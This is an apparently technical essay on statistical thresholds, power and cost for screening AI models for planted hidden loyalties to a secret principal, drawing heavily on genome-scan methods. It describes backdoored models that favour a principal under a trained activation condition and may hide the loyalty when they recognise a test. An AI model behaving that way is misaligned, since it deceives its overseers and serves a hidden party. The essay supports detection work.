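An auditor should divide the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of candidates tested, as geneticists do, rather than adopt their threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. In the test with 27 trajectories per candidate, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ means flagging counts of eight or more, which the real principal reaches 16% of the time. A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would require a count of at least eleven, which the real principal reaches 1% of the time. Geneticists also recalculate the threshold when their list of tests changes. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power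 at loci with allelic heterogeneity* uses 7.17 × 10⁻⁹ because its data contain so many rare variants. *Increased frequency of rare damaging variants in PLIN4*, a study of anorexia nervosa, corrects for only the 32 genes that an earlier family study had singled out.

The number of tests has to include everything the auditor tried. Testing each of 500 candidates under ten activation conditions makes 5,000 tests, and the threshold falls to 10⁻⁵. If the auditor also scores every transcript in two ways and reports whichever looks worse, there are 10,000 tests.

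### Four procedures on ten p-values

The Bonferroni correction is one of several procedures. Suppose an auditor tests ten candidates and wants an error rate of 5%. The table lists the five smallest p-values and the cut-off each procedure sets at each rank. The other five are above 0.1, too large to meet any procedure's cut-off.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
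|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0170 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| Candidates flagged | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

**Bonferroni** compares each p-value with 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. This controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability that a screen produces at least one false flag. Each innocent candidate has at most a 0.5% chance of a false flag, so the chance of any false flag among ten candidates is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

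**Holm's procedure** also controls the FWER. It goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of candidates not yet flagged, which is ten, then nine, then eight. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. In the table, 0.0008 and 0.0052 pass and 0.0170 fails, so the auditor flags two candidates. The looser cut-offs still control the FWER because, when the procedure reaches its first innocent candidate, it has not yet flagged any innocent ones. If there are seven of them, the cut-off is at most 0.05 / 7, and the chance that any of the seven falls below it is at most 5%. Holm's procedure flags every candidate that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, and it needs no further assumptions, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. In a screen of 500 the gain is tiny, because the second cut-off is 0.05 / 499 instead of Bonferroni's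 0.05 / 500.

**The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure** controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it as an alternative to controlling the FWER. The cut-off at rank j is j × 0.05 / 10. The auditor finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its cut-off, then flags that candidate and every candidate with a smaller p-value. In the table this is rank 4, so the auditor also flags the third candidate, although its p-value of 0.0170 is above its own cut-off of 0.0150.

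This odd-looking result follows from how the procedure estimates the share of false flags. If all ten candidates were innocent, about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them would have a p-value of 0.019 or less. Four candidates do, so the estimated false share is 0.19 / 4 = 4.8%, which is acceptable. Stopping at the third candidate would give 0.17 / 3 = 5.7%, which is too high.

**The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure** is for tests that depend on one another. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence, roughly where a high score for one candidate makes high scores for others more likely. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* explains that this result also covers test statistics that are not continuous, which include counts of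 trajectories. Candidates who share scenarios will usually be positively dependent. But the proof does not apply if a scenario makes two candidates compete for one contract, because a win for one is a loss for the other. For such cases, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure divides each Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests.

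For 500 tests the sum is 6.8, which makes the first cut-off 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is stricter than Bonferroni's 10⁻⁴, and Bonferroni already works under any dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure becomes the more lenient of the two only if it flags at least seven candidates. An auditor who expects to find one or two loyalties has no use for it. (Another variant, e-BH, also tolerates any dependence and suits searches that adapt as they go.)

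### One loyalty or many mild biases

The choice between FWER and FDR depends on how many candidates the auditor expects to be real. If none are real, the two rates are equal. Every flag is then false, so the false share of flags is 100% if the screen flags any candidate and zero otherwise. The average of that share, which is the FDR, therefore equals the probability of flagging any candidate, which is the FWER.

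With one real principal, Benjamini-Hochberg still has only slightly more power than Bonferroni. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, a principal with a p-value above 10⁻⁴ can pass only if innocent candidates also have very small p-values. For example, a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ passes if an innocent candidate's is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the chance of that is only about 10%. If the real principal's z-score averages 3, the power to detect it is 23.6% with Bonferroni and about half a percentage point higher with Benjamini-Hochberg. But if the principal's p-value is so small that it always passes, Benjamini-Hochberg raises the chance of at least one false flag from 5% to nearly 10%, because an innocent candidate then needs a p-value below 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, likewise note that controlling the FDR adds little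 power in genome scans, where real signals are rare.

Benjamini-Hochberg finds more real effects than Bonferroni when the model has many mild biases. Suppose that 50 of the 500 candidates have a real effect, with an average z-score of 3. Bonferroni would flag about 12 of them. Benjamini-Hochberg would use a p-value cut-off of about 0.003 and flag 30, plus one or two candidates with no real effect. That trade-off works well for an inventory of a model's preferences among companies. Benjamini-Hochberg is less suitable for an auditor who intends to name a single secret principal, because its guarantee covers the list as a whole, not each name on it.

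The FDR also depends on which other candidates are on the list. If the auditor includes 50 candidates that the model obviously favours, such as its own developer's products, all 50 will pass and raise the cut-off for the rest to about 0.005. The auditor can then expect two or three false flags among the remaining 450. The FDR is still within 5%, but almost all the flags outside the 50 obvious ones will be false, so known favourites should be analysed separately.

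### How likely a flag is to be true

Neither error rate tells the auditor how likely a particular flag is to be right. That also depends on how plausible the candidates were beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × power / threshold

The threshold here is the false-alarm probability of a single test. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the 500 candidates is real and has no idea which. Each candidate then has a prior probability of 0.02%, or odds of 1 to 4,999. At 80% power and a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the posterior odds are

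(1 / 4,999) × (0.8 / 0.0001) = 1.6

so the flag has about a 62% chance of being true. At a threshold of 0.05 the chance is 0.3%.

Imagining 1,000 such screens gives the same result. About 100 of them contain a real principal, and 80 of those flag it. The 1,000 screens also produce about 50 false flags, because each screen has 500 chances to raise one, each with probability 1 in 10,000. So 80 of about 130 flags are true. Controlling the FWER at 5% therefore does not mean that 95% of flags are correct.

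The table shows how the answer changes with the auditor's prior, again at 80% power.

| Prior chance that one of the 500 is real | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 10⁻⁴ | Threshold 10⁻⁵ | Threshold 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 14% | 62% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 62% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

The chance that a flag is true depends on power as well as the threshold. With 27 trajectories and a flag at a count of eight or more, the false-alarm probability is 0.0037%, which is stricter than 0.01%, but power is only 16%. With the 10% prior, a flag has a 46% chance of being true, or 33% if the count is exactly eight.

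The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which ran one of the first large genome scans, chose its threshold this way. According to Dudbridge and Gusnanto, it assumed a million independent regions, ten disease genes and 50% power, and wanted posterior odds of 10 to 1. Those assumptions gave prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. An auditor with a 10% prior who wants the same posterior odds at 80% power needs a threshold of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about six times stricter than Bonferroni.

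The number of tests does not appear in the formula. Dudbridge and Gusnanto illustrate this with a researcher who picks one variant at random, tests it alone and gets a p-value of exactly 0.05. A single test needs no correction, but claiming an association would be absurd because there was almost no reason to expect one. By their estimate, the usual 5% cut-off makes sense only when the prior odds are between even and 10 to 1 against. They suggest that the early single-gene studies failed so often because researchers were too confident in their own suspicions.

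The argument also applies to shortlists. An auditor who tests 20 names out of 500 equally plausible ones and divides 0.05 by 20 gets a threshold of 0.0025. With the 10% prior for the whole list, a flag has a 6% chance of being true. Dividing by 20 is justified only if independent evidence singled out those 20 names, such as signs of access to the training data. Similarly, the study of 32 genes for anorexia nervosa found a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, which becomes 0.0003 after correction for 32 tests, but how convincing that is depends on how well the earlier family study had narrowed down the candidate genes.

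Nobody knows the prior, but the auditor can state a range for it and report how the conclusion changes across that range. Readers should know if a flag is convincing only to someone who already thought a loyalty likely.

### Candidates who resemble one another

The Bonferroni correction counts 500 tests even if some of them nearly duplicate others. A parent company and its subsidiary may get almost the same results in the same scenarios, in which case testing both carries little more risk of a false flag than testing one. Geneticists deal with this by estimating the effective number of tests, which is the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk.

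Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated the threshold by permutation. They took people without the disease, randomly labelled half of them as patients, tested every variant and recorded the smallest p-value. They repeated this 10,000 times and set the threshold at the value that the smallest p-value fell below in 5% of the repetitions. With 359,491 variants, the threshold was about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, equivalent to correcting for 227,838 independent tests.

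A quicker method, based on the correlations between variants, gave only 33,279. Using that figure would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 30%. Another shortcut, pruning variants that are too closely correlated, reduced 7.5 million variants to 431,896 tests in *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth*. That is well below the two million that Pe'er and colleagues estimated for Africans. The two studies differ in both population and method, and the effective number of tests depends on the method and the significance level as well as the data.

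With paired tests, an auditor can use permutation in a similar way:

1. For each scenario, toss a coin. On heads, exchange every candidate's result with that of its matched control.
2. Recalculate all 500 p-values and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and set the threshold so that the smallest p-value falls below it in no more than 5% of the repetitions.

Swapping each candidate's results with its control's, for all candidates at once, preserves the correlations between candidates. The method assumes that an innocent candidate and its control are interchangeable, so it can't correct for a poorly matched control.

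Estimating the effective number of tests may not be worth the trouble. If it is 250, the threshold doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁴. In the test with 27 trajectories, the auditor would still need eight to flag a candidate, because an innocent candidate reaches seven with a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The effective number would have to fall to 175 for seven to be enough. Counting all 500 is simple and safe, and underestimating the effective number does more harm than overestimating it.

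A different problem is that the loyalty itself can spread to similar candidates. One of Lamerton and Roger's models, trained only on examples of the loyalty, also favoured politicians who resembled its principal. Their main models, which had also been trained on examples of refusing to help other politicians' supporters, almost never did this. How far a loyalty spreads may therefore depend on how carefully someone installed it.

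If several similar names pass the threshold together, the auditor should treat them as one finding until further tests separate them. Geneticists do much the same with neighbouring variants. The Wellcome Trust consortium followed up only regions where several variants showed an association, and Dudbridge and Gusnanto think this helped it avoid false positives. The auditor shouldn't require several names to pass, though, because a carefully installed loyalty may show up for only one.

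### Giving likelier principals an easier threshold

The candidates on a list are rarely equally plausible. Lamerton and Roger suggest prioritising them by threat model, and a natural way to do that is to ask who had the motive and the access to tamper with the model. Weighted testing builds such judgements into the thresholds without raising the overall error rate. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, set out the steps:

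1. Before seeing any p-values, give each candidate a weight, with a higher weight for a likelier principal. The weights must average 1.
2. Divide each candidate's p-value by its weight.
3. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the results as usual.

The same weights work with Bonferroni, where a candidate's threshold becomes its weight × 0.05 / 500. The false-alarm probabilities still add up to 5%, so even badly chosen weights are valid. For the Benjamini-Hochberg version, *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) reports that the guarantee holds for independent tests and under the same kind of positive dependence as before.

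Suppose that 50 of the 500 candidates seem much likelier than the rest, and the auditor gives them ten times the weight. The weights must average 1, so they are 5.26 for the 50 and 0.526 for the others, which makes the thresholds 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. If a test has 50% power at 10⁻⁴, its power rises to 67% for the favoured group and falls to 44% for the others. With 27 trajectories, the auditor can raise power for the favoured group from 16% to 29% by flagging those candidates at seven instead of eight. The others lose no power, because flagging them at eight already meets their stricter threshold.

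Weighting the thresholds also makes flags in the two groups about equally likely to be true. Suppose the auditor's 10% prior is split evenly, with 5% for the group of 50 and 5% for the other 450. With equal thresholds and 80% power, a flag would have an 89% chance of being true in the first group and a 47% chance in the second. With the weighted thresholds, the chances would be 60% and 63%.

In genetics, weighting has helped modestly. Roeder and Wasserman simulated 100,000 tests with 20 weak real signals. Bonferroni found two of them, and giving tenfold weight to the 5% of tests that looked most promising on other evidence raised this to five. None of the weights they tried produced a false discovery. They also describe a study of nicotine dependence that gave tenfold weight to variants in 52 receptor genes. Those genes accounted for 15% of the variants tested and 78% of the 39 discoveries.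 The 78% figure overstates the support for the method, because the heavier weights alone would raise that share and the study allowed an FDR of 40%.

Bad guesses do little harm as long as no candidate's weight is far below 1. Roeder and Wasserman find that raising the weight of a small group brings large gains if the group is well chosen and only small losses if it isn't. But a weight near zero effectively takes a candidate off the list, and someone who installs a loyalty and knows how auditors think could choose a principal they would consider implausible. The auditor should write the weights down in advance, since trying several sets and keeping the one that flags the most candidates can inflate the error rate.

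### What each mistake costs

Nothing about the number 5% is special. Wakefield (2007) describes the problem in genetics as controlling the number of false positives without missing too many interesting associations, and the right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, an auditor who wants the lowest expected cost should act on a candidate when

posterior odds > cost of a false flag / cost of a missed loyalty

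The harm from a false flag depends on what the auditor does next. A false flag wastes some computing time if the auditor only collects more trajectories for that candidate, but a mistaken public accusation can damage an innocent company or politician and discredit later audits. Missing a real loyalty may leave a government using a compromised model. An auditor can therefore use two thresholds in the same screen, a lenient one for investigating a candidate further and a strict one for naming anybody.

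Suppose that missing a loyalty is 100 times as bad as taking an unnecessary closer look. The auditor should then look again at any candidate with posterior odds above 1 to 100. In the test with 27 trajectories, a count of six is 111 times as likely for the real principal as for an innocent candidate. With the 10% prior, the posterior probability is 2.2% for a count of six and 0.5% for a count of five, so the threshold should be six. At that threshold, the auditor can expect about one false flag and has a 46% chance of catching the real principal.

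An auditor might want a 95% probability before making a public accusation, which treats a false accusation as 19 times as bad as a missed loyalty. A count of ten gives 92% and a count of eleven gives 98%, so the threshold is eleven. The real principal reaches eleven only about 1% of the time, so 27 trajectories can often justify a closer look but almost never an accusation.

False flags accumulate over repeated screens. A developer that screens 20 model versions a year, each with an FWER of 5%, can expect about one version a year with a false flag even if no model is loyal to anyone. Cutting the FWER to 1% per screen reduces this to about one every five years and lowers the threshold for 500 candidates from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

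## How many trajectories a screen needs

A strict threshold reduces the chance of flagging an innocent candidate, but it also makes the real principal harder to detect. With 27 trajectories per candidate, the principal in the running example reaches the Bonferroni threshold only 16% of the time. The auditor can improve this by running more trajectories for every candidate, and can calculate how many are needed before running any. The total depends mostly on the length of the candidate list, and opinions differ widely about that length.

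A 2026 estimate puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the US and allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to a leading company's training infrastructure raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. On this view, either list is short enough to test name by name. The figure of 25 is a rough guess and looks low, because it leaves only two or three people for each government and company.

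Lamerton and Roger are less optimistic, because their sweep has to pair every principal with every activation condition. They call a brute-force version "computationally prohibitive".

### From 25 names to 20,000 cells

We can test both claims against the figures in the table, which come from the exact binomial distribution. The calculations use the running example's rates, with the loyalty visible only in the right cell. The targets are a 5% FWER and at least 80% power.

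| Principals | Conditions | Cells | Threshold per cell | Trajectories per cell | Flag at | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 56 | 9 | 1,400 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 78 | 13 | 19,500 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 10⁻⁴ | 84 | 14 | 42,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 17 | 500,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 94 | 16 | 188,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 116 | 20 | 2,320,000 |

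A single test at a threshold of 0.05 needs 27 trajectories. Dividing the threshold by 500, to correct for 500 candidates, raises this to 84, and dividing it by another ten adds only 16 more. The increase is small because slightly higher counts are much rarer in the tail of the distribution. Lazzeroni (2010) points out that extensive multiple testing always reduces power unless the sample or the detectable effect grows. In a screen, the increase needed per cell is small, but going from 500 cells to 5,000 multiplies the total number of trajectories by 12, mostly because there are ten times as many cells to fill.

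The optimistic view is therefore right about the number of names, since even 2,000 principals need fewer than 200,000 trajectories if the auditor knows the activation condition. But an auditor who doesn't know it may need to test far more than ten conditions. The condition that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models had three parts: the user held extreme views, the user wished to act on them, and there were signs that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. An auditor who considered ten possibilities for each part would have 1,000 conditions per name. The short list of 25 principals would then need 25,000 cells and 2.9 million trajectories.

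With the 20 Petri runs per cell that Lamerton and Roger suggest, a baseline rate of 5% and a significance threshold of 10⁻⁵, the auditor would flag a cell only if it had at least eight favouring runs. Power is 87% if the loyalty shows in half the runs, as it did for their 7B model when the auditor knew everything. It falls to 58% if the loyalty shows in 40% of runs, as it did for their other two models, and to 3% if it shows in 20%. Twenty runs are therefore enough only to detect a loyalty that is obvious once the auditor finds the right conversation.

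### The usual formula gives too small a number

Textbooks give a formula for the number of trajectories needed to tell a favouring rate p₁ from a known baseline rate p₀:

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α is the threshold in standard errors, which is 1.64 for 0.05, 3.72 for 10⁻⁴ and 4.26 for 10⁻⁵. The value of z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. For the running example at 10⁻⁴ this gives

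n = [3.72 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.4]² / 0.15² ≈ 59

instead of 84. The formula assumes that counts follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. With 59 trajectories, an innocent candidate has an average count of about 3. Its count can't fall more than three below that average but can rise much further above it, so high counts are more common than the normal distribution predicts. The formula implies a flag at ten, which an innocent candidate reaches with a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than six times the intended figure. The auditor would have to flag at 12 to stay within 10⁻⁴, and power would then be 53%.

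The error matters most at strict thresholds. For a single test at 0.05, the formula gives 22 instead of 27. *KinyaMed* (2026), which plans the size of a medical evaluation set, also uses exact binomial calculations because its rates are close to 0 or 1.

In an exact calculation, adding a trajectory can lower power, because the flagging count must be a whole number and power drops each time it goes up by one. With 86 trajectories and a flag at 14, the running example has 84% power. With 87, an innocent candidate would reach 14 slightly too often, so the auditor has to flag at 15 and power falls to 78%. *KinyaMed* therefore requires 80% power at the chosen number and at each of the next nine. By that rule the running example would need 89 trajectories, which is sensible if some runs might crash or the judge might refuse to score them.

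### Weaker loyalties and higher baselines

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trajectories needed. The next table uses exact calculations for 500 candidates at a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

| Baseline rate | Real principal's rate | Trajectories per candidate | Flag at | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 534 | 48 | 267,000 |
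| 5% | 15% | 163 | 21 | 81,500 |
| 5% | 20% | 84 | 14 | 42,000 |
| 5% | 30% | 37 | 9 | 18,500 |
| 5% | 50% | 15 | 6 | 7,500 |
| 1% | 20% | 33 | 5 | 16,500 |
| 10% | 20% | 244 | 44 | 122,000 |

Nobody knows the real principal's rate in advance, and overestimating it can sharply reduce power. If the auditor plans for 20% and the true rate is 15%, 84 trajectories give 38% power instead of 81%. *KinyaMed* shows the same sensitivity. Demonstrating that a system recognises more than 91% of critical cases takes 145 cases if the true rate is 97%, 365 if it is 95% and 1,535 if it is 93%. The auditor should therefore plan for the weakest loyalty worth finding and report what that was.

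Better scenarios can save more trajectories than any statistical method. An auditor who cuts the baseline rate from 5% to 1%, for example by always offering a visibly better alternative to the candidate, needs 33 trajectories instead of 84. The saving holds only if the change doesn't also suppress the loyalty.

All these figures treat the baseline rate as known. If it is 6% instead of 5%, an innocent candidate reaches the flagging count of 14 between six and seven times as often. Estimating the baseline separately for each candidate, from a matched control of the same size, takes about 200 trajectories for the candidate and 200 for the control, or 200,000 for the whole screen. These numbers come from the version of the formula for two unknown rates. It also reproduces the sample size in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which needed 796 responses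 per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57% in an ordinary two-sided test at 0.05.

Sharing controls takes fewer trajectories. Suppose the auditor sorts the 500 candidates into ten groups of similar actors and runs 2,000 control trajectories for each group. This adds 20,000 trajectories to the 42,000 and estimates each group's baseline with a standard error of about half a percentage point. How many trajectories this saves depends on how similar the actors in each group are.

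### When the activation condition is unknown

An auditor who doesn't know the activation condition can either test each condition in its own cell or mix the conditions and look only at the candidate's overall rate. Mixing keeps the number of tests down but dilutes the effect. If the condition holds in a fraction q of the trajectories, the overall rate is

q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀ = p₀ + q(p₁ − p₀)

The difference from the baseline shrinks by a factor of q, so the required number of trajectories grows roughly as 1/q².

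If the loyalty shows under only one of ten possible conditions, the overall rate is 6.5%, compared with a baseline of 5%. Detecting that difference at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ takes about 4,900 trajectories per candidate, or 2.4 million for the screen. This is 58 times the earlier figure of 84. The rule gives a 100-fold increase because it doesn't account for skew, which inflates the required number when counts are small. Testing each condition in a separate cell takes only 1,000 trajectories per candidate, even though the threshold is ten times stricter.

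Pooling works better when a loyalty is weak but appears under every condition. If the model favours the principal in 10% of trajectories under each of the ten conditions, testing the ten cells of 100 trajectories separately has a 19% chance of producing at least one flag, while a pooled test of the same 1,000 trajectories has a 99% chance.

The auditor can run both tests on the same data and split the permitted error between them. The pooled test then uses a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and each cell uses 5 × 10⁻⁶. Power is still 99% for the weak, broad loyalty and falls from 81% to 73% for the strong, narrow one. That loss seems acceptable when nobody knows which kind to expect.

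*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports a similar contrast in audits that repeat the same questions about brands. With one model, one prompt and five runs per condition, the power to detect a large effect was 15% to 19%. Pooling eight prompts and three models gave more power, but the paper describes its pooled figures as an upper bound.

Lamerton and Roger's 7B model had a rate of 69.5% when the condition was met and 1.5% when it was not. With 1.5% as the baseline, running five trajectories and flagging the model if at least three are positive gives 83% power at a significance level of 10⁻⁴. If only one trajectory in 20 met the condition, the auditor would need about 460 trajectories for the same power. If the condition never occurred in the screen, q would be zero and running more trajectories would not help.

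### More prompts or more runs per prompt

The totals so far apply only to independent trajectories. With three runs per prompt and a correlation ρ of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 2, so the running example needs 168 trajectories per candidate instead of 84.

Whether to write more prompts depends on what they cost. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per prompt that gives the most precise rate is

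m = √[(cost of a new prompt / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

For a test of one candidate, if writing a scenario takes $20 worth of a person's time, a run costs $1 and ρ is 0.5, the formula gives four or five runs per prompt. In a screen of 500 candidates, the auditor can reuse each scenario by swapping the name, which reduces the writing cost to four cents per candidate. The formula then gives a number below one, which means running each prompt once. Writing 84 scenarios would cost $1,680. Even if the auditor needed a separate set for each of ten groups of similar actors, the total of $16,800 would be well below the cost of running the scenarios.

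### What a run costs

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured the cost of Petri audits of four commercial models. Each audit lasted up to 30 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The average cost per audit ranged from $0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to $1.53 for GPT-5.5, not counting the judge. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.60 per question for a different task, in which an agent checks benchmark questions for faults. The price stays low because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed.

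Single answers are far cheaper. *Phantom Gains* (2026) generated 3.44 million of them for $3,171, including training, which is less than a tenth of a cent each. The lowest cost was in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which sent 250 very short requests for 0.3 to 4.8 cents in total.

| Screen | Trajectories | Single answers | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 principals, one condition | 1,400 | about $1 | $1,200–2,100 |
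| 500 principals, one condition | 42,000 | about $40 | $35,000–64,000 |
| 500 principals, ten conditions | 500,000 | about $460 | $415,000–765,000 |
| 2,000 principals, ten conditions | 2,320,000 | about $2,100 | $1.9–3.5 million |

The judge adds to all of these costs. The choice of model can also raise them, since the price in *Phantom Gains* may not apply to the most expensive models.

Whether the cost is prohibitive therefore depends on who is paying and on the kind of test. A sweep of 5,000 cells with 20 Petri audits each would cost between $83,000 and $153,000. For comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about $160,000 on one of the two techniques in their paper. A large developer or a government could afford such a sweep, but many academic groups could not. It would still be much larger than what is current practice. Sheshadri and colleagues produced about 318 Petri transcripts per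 model for their auditing agent to read, and the screen of 500 candidates needs 132 times as many.

Most of the money goes on the auditor model. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that Petri used an average of 717,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per run. The auditor accounted for 65% of them and the audited model for about 15%. Prewritten conversations would avoid most of that expense, but they cannot adapt to the audited model's replies.

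Making audits realistic is also expensive. A model that recognises a test may hide its loyalty, so Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message, then had the audited model criticise them and pick the most realistic. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked which of two transcripts was a real conversation, it mistook the audit for the real one 26% of the time, up from 10%. But the cost rose to between $19 and $34 per audit, 18 to 29 times as much as before. A screen of 500 candidates would cost $0.8 million to $1.4 million.

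Whether realism is worth its extra cost depends on how much it raises the real principal's favouring rate. If the rate rises from 20% to 50%, the number of trajectories needed falls from 84 to 15, a less than sixfold reduction, and plain audits are still cheaper. If it rises from 10% to 50%, the number falls from 534 to 15, a 36-fold reduction that more than covers the extra cost. An auditor could compare the two kinds of audit on a model with a known, planted loyalty before choosing.

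The cost also recurs with each checkpoint screened. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends running automated tests at every checkpoint, from the end of pre-training through each later phase, although it doubts that tests without access to a model's internal workings can uncover sophisticated loyalties. Screening 20 checkpoints for 500 principals with plain Petri audits would cost $0.7 million to $1.3 million, even with only one activation condition.

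## Two-stage designs: a cheap first pass and a strict second

A one-stage screen runs 84 trajectories for each of the 500 candidates, although most candidates look unpromising after a few dozen. In a two-stage design, the auditor runs a short test on every candidate, drops those with low counts and runs a longer, stricter test on the rest. In the running example, this cuts the total from 42,000 trajectories to about 19,600 and slightly increases power.

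### How geneticists staged their searches

Geneticists adopted two-stage designs because measuring hundreds of thousands of variants in thousands of people was expensive. Satagopan and Elston (2003), in *Optimal two-stage genotyping in population-based association studies*, proposed testing every variant in some of the patients and healthy controls, then measuring only the most promising variants in the remaining people. The final test of those variants uses data from everyone. This design typically cost half as much as a one-stage study. Its best settings did not depend on how strong the real effects were, so researchers could choose them without knowing that in advance.

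*Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with 500,000 variants, in which each measurement costs about 17.5 times as much in the second stage because it needs a custom panel. The cheapest design tests 30% of the people in stage one and carries forward the variants with a p-value below 0.0037, about 1,850 of them. It then requires a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ in the combined data. This design costs 40% as much as an equally powerful one-stage study, with 87% of the money spent on the first stage.

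Even so, many geneticists were abandoning two-stage designs by 2009. Prices had fallen, the effects had turned out to be weak, and researchers wanted complete data so that they could study several outcomes at once. An auditor who wants an inventory of a model's preferences also needs complete data, which is a reason to prefer a single stage that collects equally good data on every candidate.

Staging is still useful when money is short. *Molecular and Pharmacogenetic Marker Evaluation in Relation to the Toxicity* is a protocol for a study of 500 children with leukaemia in India. The study design saves 80% of the measurements by testing all the markers in 20% of the patients and only the top 120 in the other 80%. The protocol gives a 90.1% probability that a relevant marker reaches the second stage, so about one in ten would be missed.

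### The running example in two stages

In stage one, each candidate gets 27 trajectories and passes if three or more favour it. In stage two, each survivor gets 80 new trajectories, and the auditor flags the candidate if 12 or more favour it.

| | Innocent candidates (499) | Real principal |
|---|---|---|
| Passes stage one | 15%, or about 75 candidates | 93% |
| Flagged in stage two, if it passes | 0.06% | 90% |
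| Flagged overall | 0.046 expected false flags | 83% |

Stage one takes 13,500 trajectories. About 76 survivors go on to stage two, which takes 6,100 more. At the Petri prices given earlier, the two-stage screen costs between $16,000 and $30,000, compared with $35,000 to $64,000 for a single-stage screen.

Each candidate that passes the first stage gets 107 trajectories in total, more than the 84 in the one-stage screen. Thomas and colleagues describe the same pattern in genetics, where the cheapest two-stage designs can need considerably more people than a one-stage study. The two-stage screen saves trajectories because the 424 innocent candidates that drop out after the first stage use only 27 each.

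The two-stage screen also performs slightly better if the auditor has overestimated the loyalty. If the model favours the real principal in 15% of trajectories instead of the assumed 20%, power falls to 43% for the two-stage screen and 38% for the one-stage screen.

The reduction in trajectories is similar for a larger search. With ten activation conditions there are 5,000 cells, and about 750 cells with no real effect pass stage one. If each cell that passes gets 100 new trajectories and the auditor flags it when at least 16 of them show the behavior, power is 81% and the total is about 210,000 trajectories instead of 500,000.

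### Why fresh data need a smaller correction

The second-stage test has a false-alarm probability of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴, about six times the Bonferroni threshold for 500 candidates. This is acceptable because an innocent candidate has to clear two hurdles to be flagged. The probability of clearing both is

0.15 × 0.00061 ≈ 9.2 × 10⁻⁵

which is just below 10⁻⁴. Multiplying by 499 gives 0.046 expected false flags, so the FWER is below 5%.

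If the auditor discards the first-stage results and keeps only the list of survivors, the second stage is an ordinary screen of about 76 candidates, because the new trajectories are independent of the old ones. The auditor can then divide 0.05 by the number of survivors and ignore the candidates that were eliminated.

The calculation multiplies the two probabilities, which is valid only if a candidate's results in the two stages are independent. The auditor therefore needs new scenarios as well as new trajectories for the second stage, because a prompt that helps a candidate pass the first stage would help it pass the second if reused.

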